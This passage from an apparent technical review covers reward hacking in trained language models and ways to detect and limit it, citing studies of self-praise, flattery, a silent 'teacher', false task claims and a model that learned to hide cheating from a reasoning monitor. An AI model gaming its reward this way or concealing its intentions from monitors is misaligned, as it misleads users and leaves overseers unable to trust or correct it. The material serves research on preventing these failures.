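The company largely accepted the objection. It said that information that helps a system understand what people want could also help it trick them, that this already happens to a lesser extent with current methods, and that any present or future method carries this risk. It also argued that companies under short-term commercial pressure would probably develop brain–computer interfaces badly, so a company with better motives should take part. The critic answered that the danger may depend mainly on how much information passes between brain and machine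 and how noisy it is, whoever builds the device.

Both sides therefore agree that a policy could exploit neural feedback, but they disagree about whether better information about people's wishes would be worth that risk. Brain signals could reduce misstatement, because an involuntary response is harder to give out of politeness than a heart emoji. But they would not prevent a policy from influencing people. A customer who believes a chatbot's false claim to have booked a flight has noticed no error, so their brain should produce no error response for even an accurate decoder to detect.

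Training directly on brain signals would also be impractical, because a large language model needs far more rewards than people wearing electrodes could provide. Developers would probably have to train a reward model on the signals instead, and the policy could then exploit that model's errors without affecting anyone's brain. AE Studio, which once hoped brain–computer interfaces would help with alignment, writes in its own history that by 2022 it thought they were unlikely to develop quickly enough.

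## Detecting that a policy is exploiting its reward

Training raises the proxy reward whether the policy is getting better at its task or better at exploiting the decoder, so a rising curve is not evidence of success. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the two cases distinguishable by building a reward from known parts. One language model gave each answer a clean score against a list of criteria, and another added 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen shortcut, such as praising itself. If $s$ is the share of answers with the shortcut, the averages satisfy

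$$\text{proxy reward}=\text{clean score}+0.5\,s.$$

A rise of 0.3 in the proxy reward could mean that the clean score rose by 0.3, or that the clean score did not change and the shortcut spread to another 60% of answers.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction following and on medical questions, rewarding one shortcut in each run. In six of the eight runs, the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exploit took hold between steps 68 and 478, and sooner when the shortcut already tended to appear in good answers. A check at step 400 would have missed the exploit in both runs that rewarded self-praise, where it took hold at steps 460 and 478, so developers need to test throughout training.

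### Fresh human judgements

The most direct test is to have people judge the current policy's answers and compare their verdicts with the decoder's scores. Suppose the decoder scores the policy's answers 0.85 points higher than the reference policy's. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer them 70% of the time. If people prefer them only 50% of the time, the decoder is overrating the current policy's answers. Old judgements can't show this, because they concern answers from before the policy changed.

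The main drawback of human evaluation is the time it takes. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 5 percentage points, and halving it takes 1,600 comparisons. At ten minutes each, the time Wen and colleagues gave evaluators for each program, 400 judgements take 67 hours. Rare exploits are also easy to miss. If 1% of answers contain one, a random sample needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Sampling the highest-scoring answers finds exploits faster, because the decoder's overestimates are concentrated there, but it misrepresents the policy's average quality, so developers also need a random sample.

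People can also make the same mistake as the decoder, or believe a false claim by the policy. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained, so it would have appeared to improve in another round of quick judgements. Judges need facts that the original raters lacked, such as the airline's record of whether a booking exists. For a brain decoder, researchers could stop the robot at random moments, ask the viewer whether the last movement was right, and check the answer against a video.

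### A second measure kept out of training

Developers can run a second, automatic measure far more often than they can consult people. If the proxy reward keeps rising after this measure has stalled or begun to fall, the policy may be exploiting the reward. Developers have to keep the measure out of the reward, and even using it to choose among many versions of a policy gradually selects for policies that benefit from its errors.

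For programming tasks, the usual second measure is a set of hidden tests. A program written to exploit the visible tests should pass those and fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, compared this method with language model judges and other automatic checks. People reviewed every case that any method flagged. Some exploits also passed the hidden tests, though this was rare when the problem was unambiguous. Some models cheated and still failed the visible tests, so examining only successful programs misses some attempts. The benchmark counted unflagged programs as honest, so it may have missed some exploits.

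A second measure will not reveal an exploit if it favours the same outputs as the decoder. In one of the runs by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favoured the self-praise.

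*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so on open-ended prompts an alarm could depend on which judge the developer had picked.

Random errors in the held-out judge cause a further problem. If the decoder's error is $e$ and the judge's is $\eta$, the gap between their scores is $e-\eta$, so a noisy judge makes the decoder look worse than it is. Two judges can correct this. If all the errors are independent and average zero, then

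$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e-\eta_1)(e-\eta_2)\big]=\mathrm{Var}(e),$$

because the judges' errors cancel. Two similar language models are unlikely to meet that condition, so Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing measures that work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a learned judge. They also derived a guaranteed limit on the decoder's error from such a pair, but with 80 pairs of maths answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

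### Language models as detectors

A language model can also look for exploits by reading the policy's answers. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave several inexpensive models 5,021 tasks with responses from six public datasets and asked them for the probability that each response was a reward hack. The ranking column gives the chance that the detector rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest response. The last column is an estimate from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, assuming half of the responses were exploits.

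| Detector | Correct ranking | False alarms | Misses (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.0% | 2.2% | 11% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.2% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.6% | 6.4% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.0% | 6.2% | 22% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.7% | 35.3% | 14% |

When exploits are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 1% of a policy's answers were exploits, about 71% of the alarms from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would be false, as would about 98% of those from GPT-5 Nano. Instead of relying on individual alarms, developers could watch for a rise in the share of flagged answers, as long as changes in the policy's style don't cause more false alarms.

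The four strongest detectors with complete results caught 25 to 28 percentage points fewer exploits in the two datasets where models used tools over many turns than in the other datasets. Those two datasets also differed in length and type of task, so tool use may not be the whole reason.

Reading answers one at a time can also miss shortcuts that look normal in a single answer, such as a friendly closing phrase that becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer ends with it. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this on their six exploited runs, without showing the detectors the clean score. A fixed monitor read three answers at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately. With or without the proxy reward, it missed all three medical runs, where the shortcuts were a closing phrase, a reassuring tone and self-praise.

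An agent that could choose which steps to read, count phrases and compare early answers with late ones found all six exploits. Its estimates of when they began were off by 20 steps on average. It cost about 5 cents per run, compared with 0.3 cents for the monitor. General coding agents also found all six, but one put the start of an exploit 302 steps too early. Every run in the comparison contained an exploit, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for runs without one.

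Detectors trained on labelled examples can miss kinds of cheating that the labels leave out. *hacktrace* (2026) studied detection while a model is writing code. Detectors trained to recognise only successful shortcuts could distinguish them from honest successes, with ranking scores of 0.85 to 0.93, where chance is 0.5. They couldn't distinguish failed attempts to cheat from honest failures, scoring 0.47 and 0.16 in two comparisons. The score of 0.16 means they usually rated the honest failure as more suspicious.

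### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models separately and compare their scores for the same answer. If the scores disagree, at least one must be wrong. The check needs no new human labels and can run on every answer, but each added model takes more compute to train and run. It also relies on the models making different mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab worked out what happens when they don't. Suppose that model $j$ gives an answer the score $q+c+u_j$, where $q$ is the true reward, $c$ is an error that all the models share and $u_j$ is the model's own error. If these errors are independent and average zero, then for $J$ models

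$$\text{variance of the average score's error}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},$$

$$\text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement here is the variance of the models' scores around their average. Error that all the models share doesn't affect this variance, as an example with four models shows.

| Type of error | $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ | $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
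|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mostly shared | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.01 |

The models with mostly shared errors disagree 25 times less, although the error variance of their average is four times as large.

Better statistics can't solve this problem. If the true reward of each padded answer were one point lower than developers thought, and every model's error on those answers were one point higher, all the scores would stay the same. Developers therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the models share a preference for padding, so they need an outside measurement. This argument is similar to the one about mirror worlds in Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

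Language model experiments have produced such shared errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined five exploits that every reward model in a group rewarded. One was a format that appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data, but in roughly half of the policy's answers after optimisation. The policy had moved to answers unlike the training data, and all the reward models extrapolated to these answers in the same wrong way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the combined score from several evaluators kept rising while the policy's accuracy on school maths problems fell.

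Using more reward models may help little. In one comparison by Afrin and Shihab, averaging four reward models reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. Averaging can still make a reward harder to exploit, but agreement between the models is weak evidence that an answer is good. Disagreement may also be a poor guide to which answers people should label next. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing answers by disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

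### Drift from the decoder's training data

The easiest measure of drift to obtain is the KL divergence from the reference policy, which many training runs already calculate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that it measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the reference policy opened one answer in ten with a compliment and the trained policy always does, that change adds 2.3 nats to the divergence. Always replacing ten words with harmless synonyms adds 46 nats if the reference policy would have chosen each synonym independently once in a hundred times. The compliment could be a serious exploit, but it adds only a twentieth as much to the divergence as the synonyms do.

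The KL divergence is also an indirect check, because it measures distance from the initial policy, while the decoder's errors depend on which answers it was trained on. A more direct check is to look for answers unlike any in the decoder's training data, such as much longer ones. This can give a warning before the true reward falls, but it also flags good answers of a new kind.

A check for unusual messages will miss exploits that look familiar. The Meta chatbot's farewells were common among the messages that earned hearts in the training data, so no single farewell would have seemed unusual. Only their frequency had changed, so a developer would have had to count them to notice.

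### Signs inside the models

*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Reading them requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

The survey describes warning signs in both the reward model and the policy. Miao and colleagues found that over-optimised answers appeared as outliers from ordinary answers in a reward model's internal representation. In other work, they found that the overall size of the activations in the policy's last layer dropped sharply during reward hacking. They link this drop to the policy producing a high-scoring template regardless of the prompt. Tracking the drop takes little extra compute because the policy already computes these activations. This measure may miss flattery tailored to the user, since such flattery depends closely on the prompt.

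Wilhelm and colleagues trained simple classifiers to estimate the probability of reward hacking from the policy's activations as it writes each token. Such a classifier could detect an exploit that the policy's written reasoning doesn't mention, but the survey rates its computing requirements as high.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures how far a policy has internalised the proxy reward, and reports that training on an exploitable reward increases this internalisation before hacking becomes visible. Across versions of a policy, the measure also tracked misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. The paper proposes it as a candidate for early warning, but developers would still need to know how often it wrongly flags healthy runs.

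All these signals can fail if developers train the policy to avoid triggering them. The survey cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and caught reward hacking in programming tasks. When the researchers made the monitor part of the reward, the model could learn to keep cheating while leaving its intentions out of its reasoning. A penalty based on activations could have a similar effect.

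### Stress tests before training

Developers can also look for a decoder's weaknesses before using it as a reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution to a maths problem. Their three tests, in order of increasing strength, were editing existing solutions, searching for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions, and training a policy on the scores.

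In the editing test, rewording a solution changed most scores by less than 0.1, as it should. But the scores often stayed high after the researchers inserted a false assumption or swapped the question for a different one. In the search test, one small reward model was very easy to fool, a larger one from the same series was harder to fool, and a third, from the Qwen series, was never fooled.

The researchers then trained policies against the small model and the Qwen model. Both policies earned high rewards, near-perfect with the Qwen model, but their accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, which had withstood the search, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write text with no mathematical content, and therefore no mistakes to penalise. There was a sign of this weakness in the editing test, where deleting the question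 lowered the Qwen model's average score by only 0.07.

For the policy trained on the small model, the team also reworded its solutions to new problems and scored them again.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so about 43% of it came from style. The rest remained but didn't make the answers correct. Rewording had made little difference to ordinary solutions in the editing test, though that test used the larger model of the series. Developers could repeat this check throughout training, since it takes little compute.

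The low accuracy is partly due to the policy's small size and the difficulty of the problems, which came from a school competition. The policy might have improved little even with a perfect reward, but a perfect reward would not have given wrong answers near-perfect scores.

Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial training run before deployment. This takes much more compute than editing solutions and requires a trustworthy measure of the result. A trial reveals only the exploits its policy finds, so a short run with a weak policy may miss exploits a stronger policy would find later.

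### Meta's correlation of 0.95

Meta's heart predictor did well on a test that did not cover its use as a reward. Han and colleagues used it to score answers from ten versions of the chatbot's model to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts it had produced in a live test. They concluded that the predictor could show in advance whether any new model would earn more hearts, and that Meta could use it, alongside other checks, to block bad releases.

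With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The larger problem is that Meta hadn't directly optimised any of the ten for hearts. Suppose that their real heart rates have a standard deviation of 10% of the average, and that the predictor wrongly adds 3% to its estimate for every percentage point of answers that contain a farewell. If the share of answers with a farewell has a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points across the ten versions, this flaw adds an error of about 0.3% and the correlation stays above 0.99. A policy trained on the predictor could then put farewells in half of its answers, which would add about 150% to its predicted hearts and nothing to its real ones.

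The test also compared averages for whole models, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. A predictor can be good at the first comparison and poor at the second. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Landesberg in which a judge chose among four answers to the same prompt. The judge's overall correlation with the correct labels greatly overstated its ability to pick the best answer.

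For a valid test, Meta would have needed to sample answers from policies trained on the heart predictor itself, at several reward weights and stages of training, including some with stronger optimisation than it planned to use. It could then have shown those answers to randomly assigned users and checked whether the gap between predicted and real hearts grew with optimisation. To test the choice among answers, it could have shown some users the highest-scoring of four answers and others one picked at random.

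Meta's later live test included two such policies, and the measured increases in hearts were consistent with the predicted ones. But the test used one million prompts per version, and it would have needed about 7 million for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points between the measured and predicted increases. Testing two policies also can't show where the predictor would fail under stronger optimisation.

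## Limiting how far the policy is optimised

Developers who find or expect an exploit can limit how far they optimise the policy instead of changing the decoder. Every such limit also blocks some improvements that the decoder would have scored correctly.

### The KL penalty and the KL budget

The most common restraint is the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers apply it to language models. The reward model scores the finished answer, and for each token $y_t$ the policy pays

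$$\tau\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is the prompt together with the answer so far. Averaged over the policy's answers, these payments add up to $\tau$ times the KL divergence. The penalty helps if the decoder is accurate on answers that the reference policy often gives and less accurate on unusual ones.

The optimal policy under this penalty is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\tau}$, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls tilting the reference policy towards high-reward answers. Suppose the reference policy gives an exploit with probability $p$, and the decoder scores it $\Delta$ points above all other answers. The optimal policy gives the exploit more than half the time once $\Delta$ exceeds about $\tau\log(1/p)$. If $p$ is one in a million and $\Delta$ is 10, it gives the exploit 2% of the time at $\tau=1$ and 99.8% of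 the time at $\tau=0.5$. Developers know neither $p$ nor $\Delta$ in advance, so they can't calculate a safe $\tau$.

Developers can set a KL budget instead of fixing $\tau$, often by adjusting $\tau$ during training to keep the divergence near a target. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because the policy still maximises the same faulty reward within a smaller region. *MONA* (2025) argues that distance from a safe policy is unrelated to risk and that the restraint is hard to tune. The law that Aouad and colleagues proposed specifies how a budget should grow with the amount of data, but not its initial size.

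Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured both the benefit and the drawback of the penalty by training two small Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer and its format or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acting as judge. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

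| Restraint | 0.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

When trained against the judge without the penalty, the larger model lost almost all its ability, and the smaller model fooled the judge with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty prevented the larger model's loss. When trained against the rule, which was much harder to fool, the smaller model scored eight points lower with the penalty than without it. For this reason, some developers, including the makers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, although the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training.

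*Gradient regularisation* restrains the policy without holding it near the reference policy. If $J$ is the policy's average proxy reward and $\nabla J$ is how steeply $J$ changes with the policy's internal parameters, training maximises

$$J-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2.$$

The second term steers training away from narrow peaks. The method assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards, so a proxy reward that differs sharply between them must be wrong. In one experiment, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers. But if the decoder overrates a wide range of similar answers, there is no narrow peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could then even cause reward hacking, though they did not observe this.

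### Early stopping and fewer draws

Early stopping ends training when a trusted measure of quality peaks. It relies on the true reward rising before it falls, and the policy misses anything useful it would have learned later. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the gold reward no more than early stopping did.

Ackermann and colleagues found a different result with a trained reward model. They stopped every run early and measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answers to a fixed set of answers. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 26.3% before training, 44.2% with early stopping alone, 52.8% with a KL penalty as well and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, early stopping alone raised the win rate only from 20.6% to 21.7%, and the KL penalty raised it to 27.6%. They tuned the strength of each restraint, which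 gives methods with a setting to tune an advantage over early stopping. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences for the reward model, so exploiting its biases would not lower the win rate.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, if training converges each time, $k$ rounds lead to the same policy as a single round with penalty weight $\tau/k$. In practice, the resets did better than any weaker penalty. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to training settling in flatter regions before each reset.

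In best-of-n, keeping $n$ small is the equivalent of early stopping. If the reference policy gives an answer with probability $p$, then $n$ draws contain it $np$ times on average, so best-of-n returns it with probability at most $np$. With 16 draws, best-of-n therefore returns a one-in-a-million exploit with probability at most 16 in a million. Neither a small $n$ nor early stopping helps if the true reward falls from the start, as it did with three of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested on programming tasks.

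### How a small KL divergence can permit an exploit

A policy that always does something the reference policy does in only one of 22,026 conversations has a divergence of just 10 nats from the reference policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested what a policy can do within such a limit. Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. The policy's reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for the student's replies.

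An ordinary per-token penalty had too little effect once the policy had found a high-reward strategy, and making the penalty large enough to restrain the policy stopped it from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed budget for the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so mutual silence was a safe source of reward. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the policy did the same, but less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

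Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total number of nats rather than the number per token, because 10 nats over a 256-token transcript is only 0.04 nats per token, which looks negligible. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, the share of silent replies stayed the same or rose, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

Another reason the reference policy can be a weak safeguard is that it has learned to imitate people from data that can't rule out everything they would never do, so it leaves some probability on such acts. If it gives one of them a probability of 1%, a policy that matches the reference policy exactly will commit that act 1% of the time. Its divergence from the reference policy will be zero, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

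Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data. After any event that is new to the imitator, some policy can get close to the maximum proxy reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator. How far it must diverge depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, not on how well the imitated people behaved. More training data raises the safe limit on divergence extremely slowly. Mixtral is not such an imitator, but the silent teacher shows the same pattern of a simple, unusual behaviour that takes little divergence to maintain.

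The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each act the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it. The probability left over is the chance that it asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. No one yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

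### The chi-squared penalty

KL divergence averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so even a huge increase in the probability of a rare answer adds little. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right].$$

| Change in the policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
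| A common answer goes from 25% to 50% | 0.14 nats | 0.33 |
| A rare exploit goes from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 nats | 100 |

The difference between KL and chi-squared divergence matters most for heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier Pareto example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but it would raise the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million.

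*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a chi-squared penalty from a definition of a reasonable proxy. The paper calls a proxy reward *correlated* if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block a motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. The paper counts a result as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up below the reference policy's.

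Their main theorem has a short proof. Rescale the proxy reward $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder $W$, which is uncorrelated with it and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

$$\tilde R=\rho R+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of $W$ above $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Therefore

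$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\;\geq\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With $\rho=0.8$, a policy that gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward at $\chi^2=4$ has gained at least 1 standard deviation of true reward. At $\chi^2=25$, the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward, since the lower bound is −1.25 standard deviations.

The theorem suggests subtracting $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, with $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original proxy under the reference policy. The penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker. If the bound is positive, the true reward has improved, but training is not guaranteed to find such a policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak in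 the worst case and propose a stricter variant.

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' actions in each situation, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy reward gave too much weight to cost, a policy gave slightly less insulin each time and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The new penalty compares *state-action frequencies*, or how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. Developers can't calculate these frequencies directly, so the method trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimates the divergence from its output.

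The table shows the median true reward over five runs in each of five tasks. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands, and higher is better in every task.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin | Chatbot | Grid game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no restraint | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
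| KL penalty on frequencies | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 16.81 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on frequencies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The chatbot gives a single answer, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing frequencies in that task. The chi-squared penalty's advantage of 0.13 there is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the insulin task, nearly all the improvement came from comparing frequencies, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. Each figure uses the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward. A developer could not know that strength, although the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. In the pandemic task, training on the true reward did far better than using the chi-squared penalty.

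### Quantilisation

A *quantiliser* ranks the reference policy's options by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to their reference probabilities. This limits the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every option rather than penalising its average. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally proposed the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal.

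Each option in the top share has its reference probability divided by $q$, and every other option has probability zero. An option at the boundary may be only partly included. The quantiliser's probability $Q(a)$ for an option $a$ is therefore at most $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q$. If $c(a)\geq0$ is a cost that the decoder does not see, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\leq\;\frac1q\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

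Suppose that one in a million of the reference policy's answers is disastrous and does 10,000 units of harm, while the rest do none. The reference policy's expected harm is 0.01 units per answer, so a quantiliser with $q=1\%$ has an expected harm of at most 1 unit. If the decoder scored the disastrous answer highest, a policy that maximised the score would give that answer every time, doing 10,000 units of harm each time.

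Best-of-n obeys the same bound with $n$ in place of $1/q$, but Taylor proved that quantilisation achieves the highest expected proxy score the bound allows. If proxy scores are normally distributed, picking from the top 10% gains 1.75 standard deviations on average, while the best of ten draws gains 1.54. But picking from the top 1% takes about 100 draws per answer. A forum post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that this is a lot of sampling for so little optimisation, and that developers would probably gain more by using a larger model.

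The bound also loosens when a policy acts many times. If a disaster takes five unusual acts in a row and the policy quantilises each act separately at $q=10\%$, the sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted reference policy would come from and how developers would choose $q$, since lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until the policy suddenly fails.

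Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the decoder can underrate an option. Without one, the reference policy's average harm could be low only because equally huge hidden benefits offset huge harms, and the quantiliser might keep only the harms. He tested quantilisers on three games with flawed rewards, using human demonstrations as the reference. The quantilisers beat a policy trained fully on the proxy in all three games, but imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilising in two.

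Everitt and colleagues applied quantilisation to corrupt rewards. Their learner first visits every situation, then picks one at random among those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Suppose that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of situations is corrupt, and that good situations are common enough for at least a share $1-\delta$ to pass the threshold. The learner picks a corrupt one with probability at most $\varepsilon/(1-\delta)$, so its average true reward is at least

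$$\delta\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which guarantees $(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)^2$. If 0.1% of situations are corrupt, the learner gets at least 0.94 out of 1, whereas an ordinary learner could get almost nothing.

In a 25-square grid with one corrupt square, a standard learner stayed on the corrupt square and earned a true reward of about 0.01. A quantiliser using the recommended threshold earned 0.77 on average when the grid had four good squares, but only 0.05 when it had one. The method needs many good options, and the version for tasks where a learner can't stay in one place is too slow for practical use.

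### Bounded rewards

Capping the proxy reward limits how much the policy can gain from a single error. In the Pareto example, a policy that gave an extreme answer 1% of the time gained 15 points, but with each score capped at 10, it would gain at most 0.1. However, all answers that score above the cap then receive the same reward, even if some are better than others.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case, but the cap has to apply to each answer's score. If developers cap the policy's average score instead, rare answers with enormous scores can still bring that average close to the cap. The policy then does best by reducing its divergence from the reference policy, which leaves it no better than the reference policy.

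*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that in tasks with several steps, developers may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step. The robot described earlier earned 0.7 on average for finishing its task in one step and 2 for fumbling through ten. Capping the total at 1 lowers its average for fumbling to 0.89, which is still more than it would earn by finishing.

A bounded reward can still favour the wrong behaviour. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths experiment, the judge could only give scores from 1 to 5, but the larger model's accuracy still collapsed when it was trained without another restraint.

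### Rare errors and broad bias

The restraints respond very differently to a rare, large error and to a common, small one. Suppose the decoder scores ordinary answers 0 and good answers 1, but slightly overrates padded answers at 1.5 and greatly overrates a very rare exploit at 20. The table shows how often each restrained policy would give good answers, padded answers and the exploit.

| Policy | Good | Padded | Rare exploit |
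|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 10% | 1 in a million |
| KL penalty, $\tau=2$ | 26% | 17% | 1.7% |
| KL penalty, $\tau=1$ | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| KL penalty, $\tau=1$, scores capped at 1.5 | 32% | 26% | 3 in a million |
| Best of 4 | 42% | 34% | 4 in a million |
| Best of 16 | 18% | 81% | 16 in a million |
| Quantiliser, $q=30\%$ | 67% | 33% | 3 in a million |
| Quantiliser, $q=10\%$ | almost 0% | almost 100% | 10 in a million |
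| Chi-squared divergence of at most 2.5 | 57% | 43% | 57 in a million |

Quantilisation, a small $n$, a chi-squared limit and capped scores all keep the exploit rare. A KL penalty alone does so only if it is strong enough for the size of the error. None of these methods stops padding from spreading, because padded answers are common under the reference policy and score well. Loosening the limits produces more padding, so they only delay the loss from this kind of error. Early stopping only delays the loss from both kinds, because it doesn't change which behaviour training favours.

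### Constraints on other objectives

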